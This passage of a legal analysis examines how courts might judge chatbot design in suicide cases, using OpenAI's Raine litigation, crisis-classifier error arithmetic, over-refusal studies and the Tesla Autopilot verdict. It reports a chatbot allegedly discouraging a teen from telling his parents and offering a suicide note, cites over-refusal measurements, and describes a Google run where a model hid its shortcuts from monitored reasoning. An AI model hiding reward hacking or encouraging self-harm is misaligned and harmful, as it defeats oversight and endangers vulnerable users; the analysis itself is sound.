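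A defendant also usually can't object that a healthier person would have suffered less. Hayward, a lawyer writing about an Oregon case, describes an instruction that let jurors hold the defendant liable for all of the injuries, even if an earlier "infirm condition" had made them worse. The developer has to argue more narrowly that the illness would have led to the same injury at about the same time. A psychiatrist might support this argument if the user had made a suicide plan before opening the chatbot, and might reject it if the user had lived with the same illness for ten years without an attempt.

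It is also possible that the user would have ignored the fixed response, got around it by claiming to be writing a story, or asked another chatbot. Each possibility adds a step to the proof. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 90% chance that the classifier would have flagged the message, an 80% chance that the user would then not have worked around it or gone elsewhere, and a 65% chance that the response would in that case have prevented the attempt. Every step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is

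0.90 × 0.80 × 0.65 ≈ 47%

Jurors judge the elements of a claim separately, but these steps are all part of one element, causation, so jurors should judge them together and the user should lose. If a rerun makes the flag certain, the total probability rises to 52% and the user wins. A technical result that seems minor can therefore decide a close case.

Suicidal crises often pass, so even a delay can save a life. This weakens the argument that a determined person would have found another way. Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) followed up 515 people who had been stopped from attempting suicide at a bridge in California, and found that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. But these people had been physically stopped, whereas a user can dismiss a helpline message with one tap and open another app within seconds.

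The user in the example case survived and can testify about what would have helped. Jurors may find this persuasive, but the user has a financial interest in the answer and may sincerely overestimate, in hindsight, how much a phone number would have helped. In a case about a death, this testimony is unavailable.

Causation is simpler when the user did not intend any harm. In the epilepsy medicine case that Law360 reports, a neurologist could explain how stopping the medicine can kill. The parents would mainly have to prove that their daughter would have kept taking it, or asked a doctor, if ChatGPT had refused to draw up the schedule.

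### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

In its answer to the Raines' complaint on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to the filing, Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also said that he was taking a medication that could worsen such thoughts (aggregoctt, *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*).

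The company also blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. Feedbagel's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations* lists the terms the company relied on, which forbid teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone from bypassing its safeguards or using it for self-harm.

Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, replied that OpenAI had ignored the most damaging facts. Malik, in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, quotes him as saying that the company rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing, and that ChatGPT talked Adam out of telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. Edelson added that OpenAI had no explanation for Adam's last hours, when ChatGPT encouraged him and offered to write a suicide note. On misuse, he said that Adam had used ChatGPT in exactly the way OpenAI had programmed it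 to act.

The 100 referrals are OpenAI's best evidence on causation. If Adam did not act on so many suggestions to seek help, one more might have made no difference. This would be a serious problem for a plaintiff who proposed only a message with a helpline number. But the Raines propose that ChatGPT refuse to discuss methods and end such conversations. The chatbot that gave Adam the referrals also kept helping him, according to his parents, so the referrals don't show what he would have done if it had stopped.

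Misuse looks like a weaker defence. A maker generally has to design for misuse it can reasonably foresee. OpenAI had written guidelines for conversations about suicide and had software scoring messages for self-harm, which suggests it foresaw such conversations. Banning them in the terms of use does not make them unforeseeable. OpenAI has a stronger argument in the user's bypassing of a safeguard, because that bears on whether a stricter one would have worked.

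The public evidence is incomplete. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that the complaint quoted only selected parts of the chats. The company filed the transcripts under seal and added in December that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. Counts from the chats also need careful interpretation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the original complaint alleged ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, but that total may well include suggestions to call a suicide helpline.

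### Self-harm as an intervening act

Even when but-for causation is clear, a later event can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Such an event is called a superseding cause, and many states have traditionally treated suicide as one. Washington's highest court ruled nearly a century ago that an intentional suicide breaks the chain of causation, according to the law firm Dechert (2024). In a more recent case against Amazon over a toxic chemical, a federal judge held that a failure to warn could not have caused the deaths, because the label gave warnings and the buyers had chosen the product because it was dangerous.

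The rule has since changed in Washington. *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc* involved four people who died after buying the same kind of chemical from Amazon. A lower court threw out their families' claims because it considered suicide a superseding cause. The state's supreme court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2026, in an opinion by Justice Whitener. It held that suicide did not bar the claims and that Amazon had a duty to take reasonable care in selling the product, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fails to Stop Reinstated Teen Suicide Substance Claims* (2026). The families still have to prove causation.

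The ruling does not bind other states, but its reasoning applies to chatbots at least as well as to online shops. EPIC's *Washington Supreme Court Allows Suicide Kit Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* describes the privacy group's argument that Amazon's extensive customer data helped it foresee how customers would use the product. A shop has to infer customers' intentions from purchases and searches, while a chatbot developer may have a risk score and messages in which the user states their intentions.

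California law, which will govern many of the San Francisco cases, is less favourable to plaintiffs. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeals court held that a careless defendant is not liable for a suicide if the person understood the act and could have controlled the impulse. The defendant may be liable if its carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. This test is poorly suited to cases where the person was already ill and the complaint is that a safeguard was missing, and California's courts may have to reconsider it in the coordinated cases.

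Judges can also end a case because the link between the design and the harm is too remote. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using the video-call app FaceTime hit a family's car, and the family argued that Apple should have locked the app for drivers. The case was dismissed before any evidence was heard, and a California appeals court upheld the dismissal. Someone suing over a chatbot can answer that FaceTime only distracted the driver, whereas the chatbot's reply was about the act that caused the injury. In a case over Tesla's driver assistance, described in a later section, the judge let the jury decide whether the driver's own carelessness broke the chain of causation.

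### What trials show about chatbots and their users

The figures of 4 and 3 injuries per 10,000 users are invented, and no published trial appears to have measured such rates for two chatbot designs. The available trials measure feelings, attitudes or the use of crisis services.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging one. They also varied whether people talked about personal matters. The voice versions at first seemed to reduce loneliness and emotional dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. This cannot show that heavy use caused the loneliness, because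 participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to it more.

Evidence on sycophancy is more relevant to claims about training. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. Participants who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right, less willing to repair the relationship and more trusting of the model than those who received less flattering replies. This is good evidence that a model's manner can change what people think and intend. It doesn't show that flattery leads to suicide attempts, and the changes appeared after brief exchanges, not months of use.

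A chatbot can also help people with a mental illness. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with a waiting list among 210 adults. Symptoms of depression and anxiety improved more in the chatbot group. But the trial did not compare two chatbot designs, so a court cannot use it to decide which of two designs is safer.

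An older trial tested the system most similar to the crisis classifier. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied Koko, a mental health app that used classifiers to find posts from people in crisis and then referred them to crisis services. A randomly chosen group of users also received a short automated exchange meant to overcome their reasons for not seeking help. Among those who answered a follow-up a few hours later, this group was 23% more likely to have used a crisis service. The wording of an automated response can therefore affect what people in crisis do next. But fewer than half answered the follow-up. Both groups also received referrals, so the trial did not measure the effect of a referral compared with none.

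Measuring injuries directly would take an enormous trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4 to 3 injuries per 10,000 at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need, in each group, about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0004 + 0.0003) / 0.0001² ≈ 550,000 users

A large developer has enough users to run a controlled trial of a safeguard, but it would seldom learn who had been injured, and it could not ethically withhold a safeguard it already believed would save lives. For now, a plaintiff will have to prove specific causation mainly with the log, the user's history and a clinician's opinion, unless the law presumes causation.

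## Weighing the harm avoided against the cost to other users

A crisis classifier scans every user's messages, so the design that might have helped the injured user would also interrupt people who are in no danger. Because the risk-utility balance takes those people into account, jurors need to know how many users the classifier would interrupt, how many of them are in danger, and how the interruption affects them.

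### How many alarms would be right

By OpenAI's estimate from October 2025, about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On a chatbot with one million weekly users, that would be 1,500 people, leaving 998,500 others. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of the 1,500. The rest depends on its false alarm rate:

| Each week, per million users | False alarm rate of 1% | False alarm rate of 0.1% |
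|---|---|---|
| Users with signs of planning whom the classifier finds | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Users with signs of planning whom it misses | 150 | 150 |
| Other users whom it interrupts | 9,985 | about 1,000 |
| Share of interventions that are correct | 12% | 57% |

At the 1% rate, the classifier leaves 99 out of 100 harmless users alone, yet about seven in every eight of its interventions are mistakes. This happens because harmless users outnumber the others by more than 600 to one. In general, if p is the share of users in danger, d the share of them that the classifier detects and f the false alarm rate, then

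share of interventions that are correct = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that its estimates may change materially, so an expert should show the jury a range of results. For example, with a false alarm rate of 1%, 4% of interventions would be correct if the true figure were 0.05% of users, and 21% would be correct if it were 0.3%.

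OpenAI's figure covers explicit signs, but the user in the example case mentioned no plan. To catch that user's message, the expert might have to lower the classifier's threshold, which would raise the false alarm rate. The expert has to use the same threshold to show that the classifier would have flagged this user and that it would rarely raise false alarms about other users. Using a low threshold for the first claim and a high one for the second would be misleading.

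### What a test of a real filter shows

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a crisis filter made by Verily, a health technology company that employs eight of the paper's nine authors. The first test used 1,800 simulated messages, half of which described crises such as abuse, psychosis or suicidal thoughts. The filter caught 99% of the crises and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the other messages. On 794 messages from an outside dataset, it caught 98% of the crises but wrongly flagged 14% of the other messages.

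The researchers then projected what share of the messages the filter flagged would actually describe a crisis if 0.5% of all messages did. The share was 38% using the error rates from their own messages and 3.4% using those from the outside dataset. OpenAI says about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, the same calculation gives about 6% and 0.3%.

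The choice of harmless messages probably explains much of the gap. The harmless messages in Verily's own set were about topics like appointments, insurance and test results, which a decent filter should not mistake for a crisis. A chatbot's users also write about grief, quote song lyrics and make bitter jokes about work. An expert who leaves such messages out of the test will make the classifier look better than it is.

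The number of messages matters too. *Beyond Simulations* uses the rule of thumb that if a test of n cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To show that a false alarm rate is below 0.1%, an expert would therefore need about 3,000 harmless messages with no false alarms, and Verily's set had only 900.

Finally, a false-alarm rate per message can understate the share of users affected. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and a user sends 50 of them in a week. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. This classifier could interrupt five times as many people as the 1% in the table, even though its rate per message is a tenth of that figure.

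### What happens to a user who is wrongly flagged

Whether seven mistakes in eight is acceptable depends on what the classifier sets off.

| Intervention | Cost to a user in no danger | Limits for a user in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner beside the reply | A moment's annoyance | A harmful reply still appears |
| Fixed response in place of the reply | One lost answer, perhaps a feeling of rejection | The user can ignore it and carry on |
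| Ended conversation | Lost work or lost comfort | The user may go to another chatbot |
| Review by a person | A stranger reads a private conversation | Help may come too late |
| Call to a relative or the police | Exposure, fear and possibly force | A frightened user may hide the next crisis |

The mental health chatbot in *Beyond Simulations* uses the first of these, a banner with crisis resources that its classifier displays. In the example case, the banner would have appeared beside a reply telling the user that the feeling made sense. The user's expert proposes the fixed response because it removes that reply, though it burdens other users somewhat more than the banner does.

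Some invented figures show how the comparison could work. Suppose the fixed response prevents one suicide attempt a week among the 1,350 users it correctly reaches, most of whom would not have made an attempt that week anyway, and that the average loss from an attempt is $2 million. The classifier is then worth having if each of the 9,985 false alarms costs the user less than about $200. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the limit rises to about $2,000. Hardly anyone would pay $200 to avoid seeing a helpline number, so the fixed response passes easily even if the estimate of attempts prevented is several times too high. A police visit might well cost more than $200 in officers' time alone, so sending police could fail the same test.

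Nelson and colleagues conclude that people should check the alerts from such a filter. Human review protects users from the harsher interventions but is expensive. On a service with 100 million weekly users, the classifier with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 1.1 million people a week. If each check took five minutes, the developer would need about 2,400 full-time reviewers, compared with about 490 at the 0.1% rate.

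An expert could instead propose two thresholds, with a low one that displays a helpline and a high one that sends the conversation to a reviewer. This limits the harsher measure to the clearest cases. Another way to reduce the burden on users, described in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), is to let them name a trusted contact in advance. Calling a friend the user has chosen is much less intrusive than calling the police.

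### Which costs count

McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026), a newsletter from a law firm that defends companies, asks whether a "safer" algorithmic design is simply a less effective one. The answer depends on what the design is supposed to do. If a classifier shortens conversations and the developer earns less, the user may still have lost nothing of value. The developer would have a much better argument if it could show that users got worse answers.

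Computing cost and delay will probably matter least for a classifier, since Anthropic's later weapons classifiers needed little extra computing. The loss of privacy is harder to measure. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compares conversations with a chatbot to those with a doctor or lawyer and says they deserve similar protection. He makes exceptions for the most serious risks, including threats to someone's life, which the company may pass to human reviewers. If a developer already scans messages for misuse, it can count only the loss of privacy that the crisis classifier adds, such as a reviewer reading the conversation, and not the scanning itself.

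Age checks also produce false alarms. Altman says that ChatGPT will treat users as under 18 if OpenAI's software is unsure of their age, and that some adults may have to show identification. ChatGPT may help adults, but not teenagers, with a story that depicts a suicide, so an adult novelist whom the software mistakes for a teenager would lose that help.

The most serious harm may be to people in distress. A fixed response can cut off a conversation that was helping them, and the trial of a therapy chatbot described in the previous section suggests that such conversations can relieve depression. This can happen whether the alarm is correct or false, so a jury should not assume that all 1,350 users whom the classifier correctly flags are better off.

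### How often chatbots refuse harmless requests

If the alternative is a different training method, the main drawback for other users is often over-refusal, where the chatbot refuses harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program.

Refusal rates vary widely between collections of test prompts. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models in August 2026 and found that they refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject. A plaintiff would quote the XSTest figures and a developer the FalseReject ones. Neither collection shows how often the models refuse ordinary requests, because the prompts are chosen to be confusing.

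Jordan also distinguished refusals by the model from blocks by a separate classifier. In a third collection of prompts, a classifier blocked 17.4% of those sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. An expert should make the same distinction, since a plaintiff who proposes a classifier doesn't have to justify refusals that come from the model's training.

Safety and over-refusal often rise together. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a study of 32 models in which the rank correlation between a model's safety score and its over-refusal rate was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. A comparison between models cannot show that every safety improvement increases over-refusal, although a developer could use it to argue that any safer chatbot will refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in a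 set of coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more harmless ones. It also reports that Opus 5 kept a high rate of safe replies to harmful requests while having one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Because the effect varies, the expert has to measure how many more harmless requests the particular alternative design would refuse.

A safeguard's average effect can hide a heavy burden on some users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards cautiously and that they sometimes catch harmless requests. When they trigger, an older model answers instead. This happens in less than 5% of sessions on average, including those where the safeguards were right to trigger. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that one outside tester, Vals AI, found refusals on nearly 100% of its biology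 and cybersecurity questions. A safeguard that most users never notice can therefore make the product nearly useless to a biologist. Similarly, a crisis classifier might hardly affect people who use a chatbot for spreadsheets but constantly interrupt hospice nurses and bereavement counsellors.

False alarm rates can fall quickly. By September 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than those on Fable 5 had at launch in June, though they still blocked some harmless uses. A court should therefore use the false alarm rate the developer could have achieved at the time of the conversation, which may be much higher than the rate an expert achieves with newer tools at the time of trial.

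### How OpenAI tightened and then relaxed ChatGPT

OpenAI publicly made this trade-off in August 2025. Its post *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds, which normally means more false alarms.

On 14 October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). He said the company would relax the restrictions in most cases because it now had new tools and had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

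This episode supports a developer's claim that restrictions burden healthy users, but Altman gave no figures, and OpenAI would need a witness with data to prove how large the burden was. A plaintiff could point out that OpenAI thought the restrictions were worth that burden until it had better tools. The plaintiff could also argue that a more precise safeguard burdens other users less than a blunt one, since the new tools allowed OpenAI to relax the restrictions.

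### When the alternative creates new dangers

An alternative design must not create dangers as great as those it removes. A safeguard against a rare harm can easily break this rule, because it affects so many people that a very small risk to each of them can add up to as much harm as the safeguard prevents.

Suppose a developer sent the police to every user the classifier flagged. Suppose a visit prevents a suicide attempt by one in 500 of the users who really show signs of planning one, and one visit in 5,000 ends in a serious injury. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the visits would prevent about 2.7 attempts a week per million users and cause about 2.3 injuries. The distress of nearly 10,000 people visited because of false alarms would easily make the harm greater than the benefit. At a 0.1% rate, the visits would cause only about 0.5 injuries, and jurors could reasonably disagree about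 the design.

A test that seems to show an improvement can also miss a new danger. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before it answers. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which means scoring well without doing the task properly. Mentions of shortcuts in the notes fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

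Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more of Google's findings. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. In a similar run without the penalty on the notes, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and Google did not use it for any released model, so it is more useful as a warning about the method than as a measure of how common the problem is.

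An expert who counted only what the model wrote about shortcuts would have reported an improvement, even though the behaviour was getting worse and harder to detect. Similarly, if a developer penalised a chatbot for phrases that endorse despair, the chatbot could stop using those phrases but still agree with the user in other words. An expert who proposes a training method should therefore test it with measures that were not used in the training. A separate classifier carries less of this risk because it leaves the trained model unchanged.

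### One victim in court and millions of users outside

Jurors in a chatbot case see a person with a permanent injury, or that person's parents, but not the unidentified users who would have lost a comforting late conversation to a false alarm. Jurors also know how the conversation ended, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was. Developers can therefore object that a jury will undervalue the loss to other users, regardless of the judge's instructions.

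In *Dawson v. Chrysler* (1980), a police car slid sideways into a steel pole, and the jury found that the car's frame should have been more rigid. Chrysler had evidence that a flexible frame protects people better in most crashes because it absorbs the impact. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict but worried that a jury in another case might hold Chrysler liable for a frame that was too rigid. A chatbot developer could face the same problem if one jury blames it for failing to call the police and another blames it for calling them.

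One reply is that most of the people a classifier would save are also absent from the courtroom. The plaintiff is there, but the others are as anonymous as the users the classifier would annoy, and most injured people never sue. A table of weekly counts lets the court consider both groups. The judge can also have jurors answer written questions about the size of each group before they decide whether the design was defective.

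The developer is also well placed to speak for its other users. It has their conversations, can measure false alarms on real traffic, and can afford to hire clinicians and statisticians. If it offers no figures, jurors may fairly wonder why. The objection has more force when the numbers are close, as with police visits, than when a low-burden measure like the helpline passes by a wide margin.

A harder version of the objection is that a user who attempts suicide after a harmful reply has a large claim, while one who loses an evening's conversation to a false alarm has no injury worth suing over. If juries make mistakes in both directions, developers will pay mainly for having too few safeguards, and may respond by making their systems refuse too much. But annoyed users can cancel their subscriptions or switch to a rival. Within two months of announcing that it would tighten its thresholds,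 and while lawsuits over suicides were pending, OpenAI promised to relax its restrictions, so ordinary users also exert strong pressure.

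## How courts handled driver assistance, vehicle software and social media

No jury has yet decided whether a chatbot should have been designed differently, but juries have decided similar questions about driver assistance, engine software and social media. The most useful record comes from *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about Autopilot.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic, but the driver still has to watch the road. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes a fatal Autopilot crash in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road, a rural two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. The cruise control was limited to 45 miles per hour there,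 but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down.

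Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. They relied on two experts: Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs crashes, and Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems. Their opinions came down to three changes that Tesla could have made:

| Proposed change | Best evidence that it was possible in 2019 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot works only on the roads it was designed for | Tesla's own expert said the company could have done it | McGee might have reached for his phone anyway |
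| Stricter checks on the driver's attention, with longer lockouts | Some cars already watched the driver with a camera | Nobody knows whether a lockout would have applied that night |
| A warning or automatic braking when the car detects an obstacle like the Tahoe | The car had detected the Tahoe | The experts could not name a car that would have reacted |

In June 2025, Bloom ruled on which of these opinions the jury could hear.

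### Limiting Autopilot to suitable roads

Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road had sharp curves, cross traffic, cyclists and no central divider. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should not have worked outside its operational design domain, the engineering term for the conditions a system is built for.

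They easily showed that this was feasible. The car could use its GPS to identify the class of road it was on, and could already restrict its speed on that basis. Autosteer would not work if the driver's seat belt was unfastened or the headlights were off, so Tesla was willing to overrule drivers in some situations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules for carmakers, had recommended a limit of this kind to Tesla and five other companies. Bloom let both experts give this opinion.

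The evidence about rival cars was weaker than it looked. Bloom accepted that at least two other manufacturers had restricted their systems by 2019. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) counted only one such car, the Cadillac CT6, compared with more than 70 models that had driver assistance without such a limit. Cummings had also cited Ford, but Ford did not release its system until 2021. Tesla added that the Cadillac was a poor comparison because its drivers could take their hands off the wheel. Bloom thought this was for the jury to weigh.

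Tesla's better argument was that if Autopilot makes driving safer, switching it off on thousands of miles of road would make other drivers less safe. Tesla says the plaintiffs never showed that doing so would improve safety overall. In a state that requires a full risk-utility comparison, they would have needed some estimate of how often cars crash on such roads with and without Autopilot.

### Locking out an inattentive driver

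The car gauged a driver's attention by the force of the hands on the steering wheel. After three warnings, Autopilot switched off for the rest of the drive. Tesla called this a "strikeout". But a driver could restore Autopilot by stopping, putting the car in park and setting off again. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, and on average he turned Autopilot back on within two and a half minutes. On his last drive, he had had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

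Moore proposed a week-long lockout. Tesla objected that this rule would have changed the timing of McGee's earlier strikeouts, so nobody could say whether he would have been locked out on the night of the crash. Bloom called the objection persuasive but said it affected only the weight of Moore's opinion. An expert who reruns a chatbot conversation faces the same uncertainty once the alternative design changes an early reply.

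She reasoned that McGee would either have driven more carefully to keep Autopilot or have continued misusing it and probably lost it. A third possibility is that he would have kept his hands on the wheel just often enough to avoid a lockout and still reached for his phone that night.

Moore had little evidence that lockouts change behaviour. What he called an empirical study consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom agreed with Tesla that this was not a study, but let Moore rely on the conversations as part of his experience. She also pointed out that Tesla had since introduced a week-long lockout itself and could hardly say that it expected no benefit. Rule 407 limits what jurors may hear about such a fix, but a judge may consider evidence that the jury cannot when deciding whether to admit an expert.

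Cummings proposed a camera that watches the driver's face. Tesla replied that McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, so better monitoring would have made no difference. Bloom thought this was the problem, because the car had registered McGee as attentive while he was looking for his phone. Tesla itself says four cars had such cameras at the time, which makes this alternative easier to prove than one that exists only in an expert's report.

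Bloom excluded two of Moore's opinions. The first was that Tesla gave new owners too little training, but Moore didn't say what Tesla should have taught them or how that would have reduced the risk. The second was that releasing Autopilot as "beta" software was dangerous, but he didn't explain what Tesla meant by the word. Bloom let Cummings testify about training because Cummings had linked her opinion to McGee's testimony and to what Tesla's experts admitted. An AI expert who says only that a developer should have done "more safety testing" would be making the same mistake as Moore, by not saying what testing was needed or how it would have reduced the risk.

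### Braking for an obstacle

The third proposal had the least evidence to support it. Moore could not name another car that would have braked or given a warning. He thought the angle of the Tahoe, the poor light and the car's speed probably explained why the Tesla had not reacted. When Tesla's lawyers asked Cummings how the system should have worked, she said this was a question for Tesla's engineers.

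Bloom admitted the opinions because Florida does not require plaintiffs to prove a reasonable alternative design. They could instead show that an ordinary consumer would have expected the car to brake or sound an alarm in time. In Texas, which does require that proof, the plaintiffs would probably have lost this part of the case.

Whether a warning could have come in time is a matter of arithmetic. According to Cummings, the car detected the stop sign 61 metres ahead. In the reconstruction that Tesla's expert used, the Tahoe stood about 42 metres past the sign, so the car had about 103 metres left. At 62 miles per hour it was covering 27.7 metres a second, and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared would have stopped it in

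27.7² / (2 × 8) ≈ 48 metres

That leaves 55 metres, or about two seconds, for McGee to hear an alarm, look up and brake. That is little time, but it could be enough, and even a late reaction would have made the impact less severe. There is no such formula for predicting what a person in despair will do after reading a helpline number.

The calculation leaves open whether the car should have reacted to what it detected. Tesla says that the detections came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and did not control the brakes. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. Tesla says that the plaintiffs' experts did not dispute this. The plaintiffs had therefore shown that the car could detect the danger, but not that a car designed to act on such detections would be safer overall.

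### Whether McGee would have looked up

Cummings conceded that it would be "speculative" to say McGee would have left his phone alone if Autopilot had not been available. Moore agreed that McGee could have been distracted and crashed without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign in ordinary cars.

Cummings was more confident about the remedy in a recall that Tesla carried out after federal regulators criticised Autopilot's checks on drivers. She thought it would "probably" have prevented the crash because McGee would "probably" have been suspended from using Autopilot that day. This requires both that McGee was suspended and that he then drove safely, which is less likely than either alone. But the threat of suspension could also have made him more careful without one, which would raise the probability that the remedy would have prevented the crash.

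Judge Bloom let the jury decide causation. Under Florida law, the plaintiffs had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury, and she said they did not have to rule out every other possibility. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, so jurors could infer that he would have been more attentive without it. Tesla argued that his recklessness was the only cause, but Bloom replied that an injury can have several causes.

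The warnings in the car's log show how often McGee was inattentive with Autopilot on, but not whether he was more attentive with it off, because the system gave those warnings only while Autopilot was running. Neither side seems to have filled this gap with other evidence. A chatbot's conversation log has a similar limit, since it doesn't record how the user copes without the chatbot.

If other judges follow Bloom, the user in the example case could get to a jury without evidence from a controlled trial. A psychiatrist could reason from the log and the user's history, as Moore reasoned from McGee's strikeouts, and admit on cross-examination that nobody can be certain. A stricter judge could call the same reasoning a guess.

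### Tesla's crash tests

Tesla had an expert too. Ryan Harrington tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from 2019 to show that no car of that year would have prevented the crash. He did this in three phases:

| Phase | Conditions | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daylight, 25 miles per hour, approaching a target in the same lane from behind | Excluded |
| 2 | Night, about 60 miles per hour, approaching the side of a vehicle | Admitted |
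| 3 | Night, McGee's speed, a black 2010 Tahoe, road signs and a flashing red light | Admitted |

Tesla argued that the first two phases did not have to resemble the crash because they only illustrated what the technology could do. Bloom disagreed because Tesla wanted jurors to draw the same conclusion from all three phases. She required each one to be substantially similar to the crash, and phase 1 was not.

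The plaintiffs' most serious objection was that Harrington had left the cars' driver assistance off. Tesla said this was accurate because McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. The parties disagreed about which functions were still working, so Bloom admitted the tests and said she would probably tell jurors about the difference. A similar dispute could arise in a chatbot case over which system instructions or stored memories were active. The judge might let each side show a rerun based on its own version of the facts.

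Harrington's tests also showed less than Tesla needed. Florida law requires jurors to consider the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product was made. That knowledge can be ahead of what is on sale, so the failure of three cars in a test does not prove that nobody could have built one that passed.

### The verdict and the appeal

Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2025 the jury found the company liable. Jurors put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School (2025). Tesla has to pay $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

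The jury could have reached its verdict without accepting any of the three proposals as a reasonable alternative design, by finding only that the car was less safe than its owner would expect. Jurors were also considering a claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers.

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports Tesla, arguing that drivers in 2019 did not expect these features and that the verdict will discourage carmakers from adding new ones (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three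 times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July.

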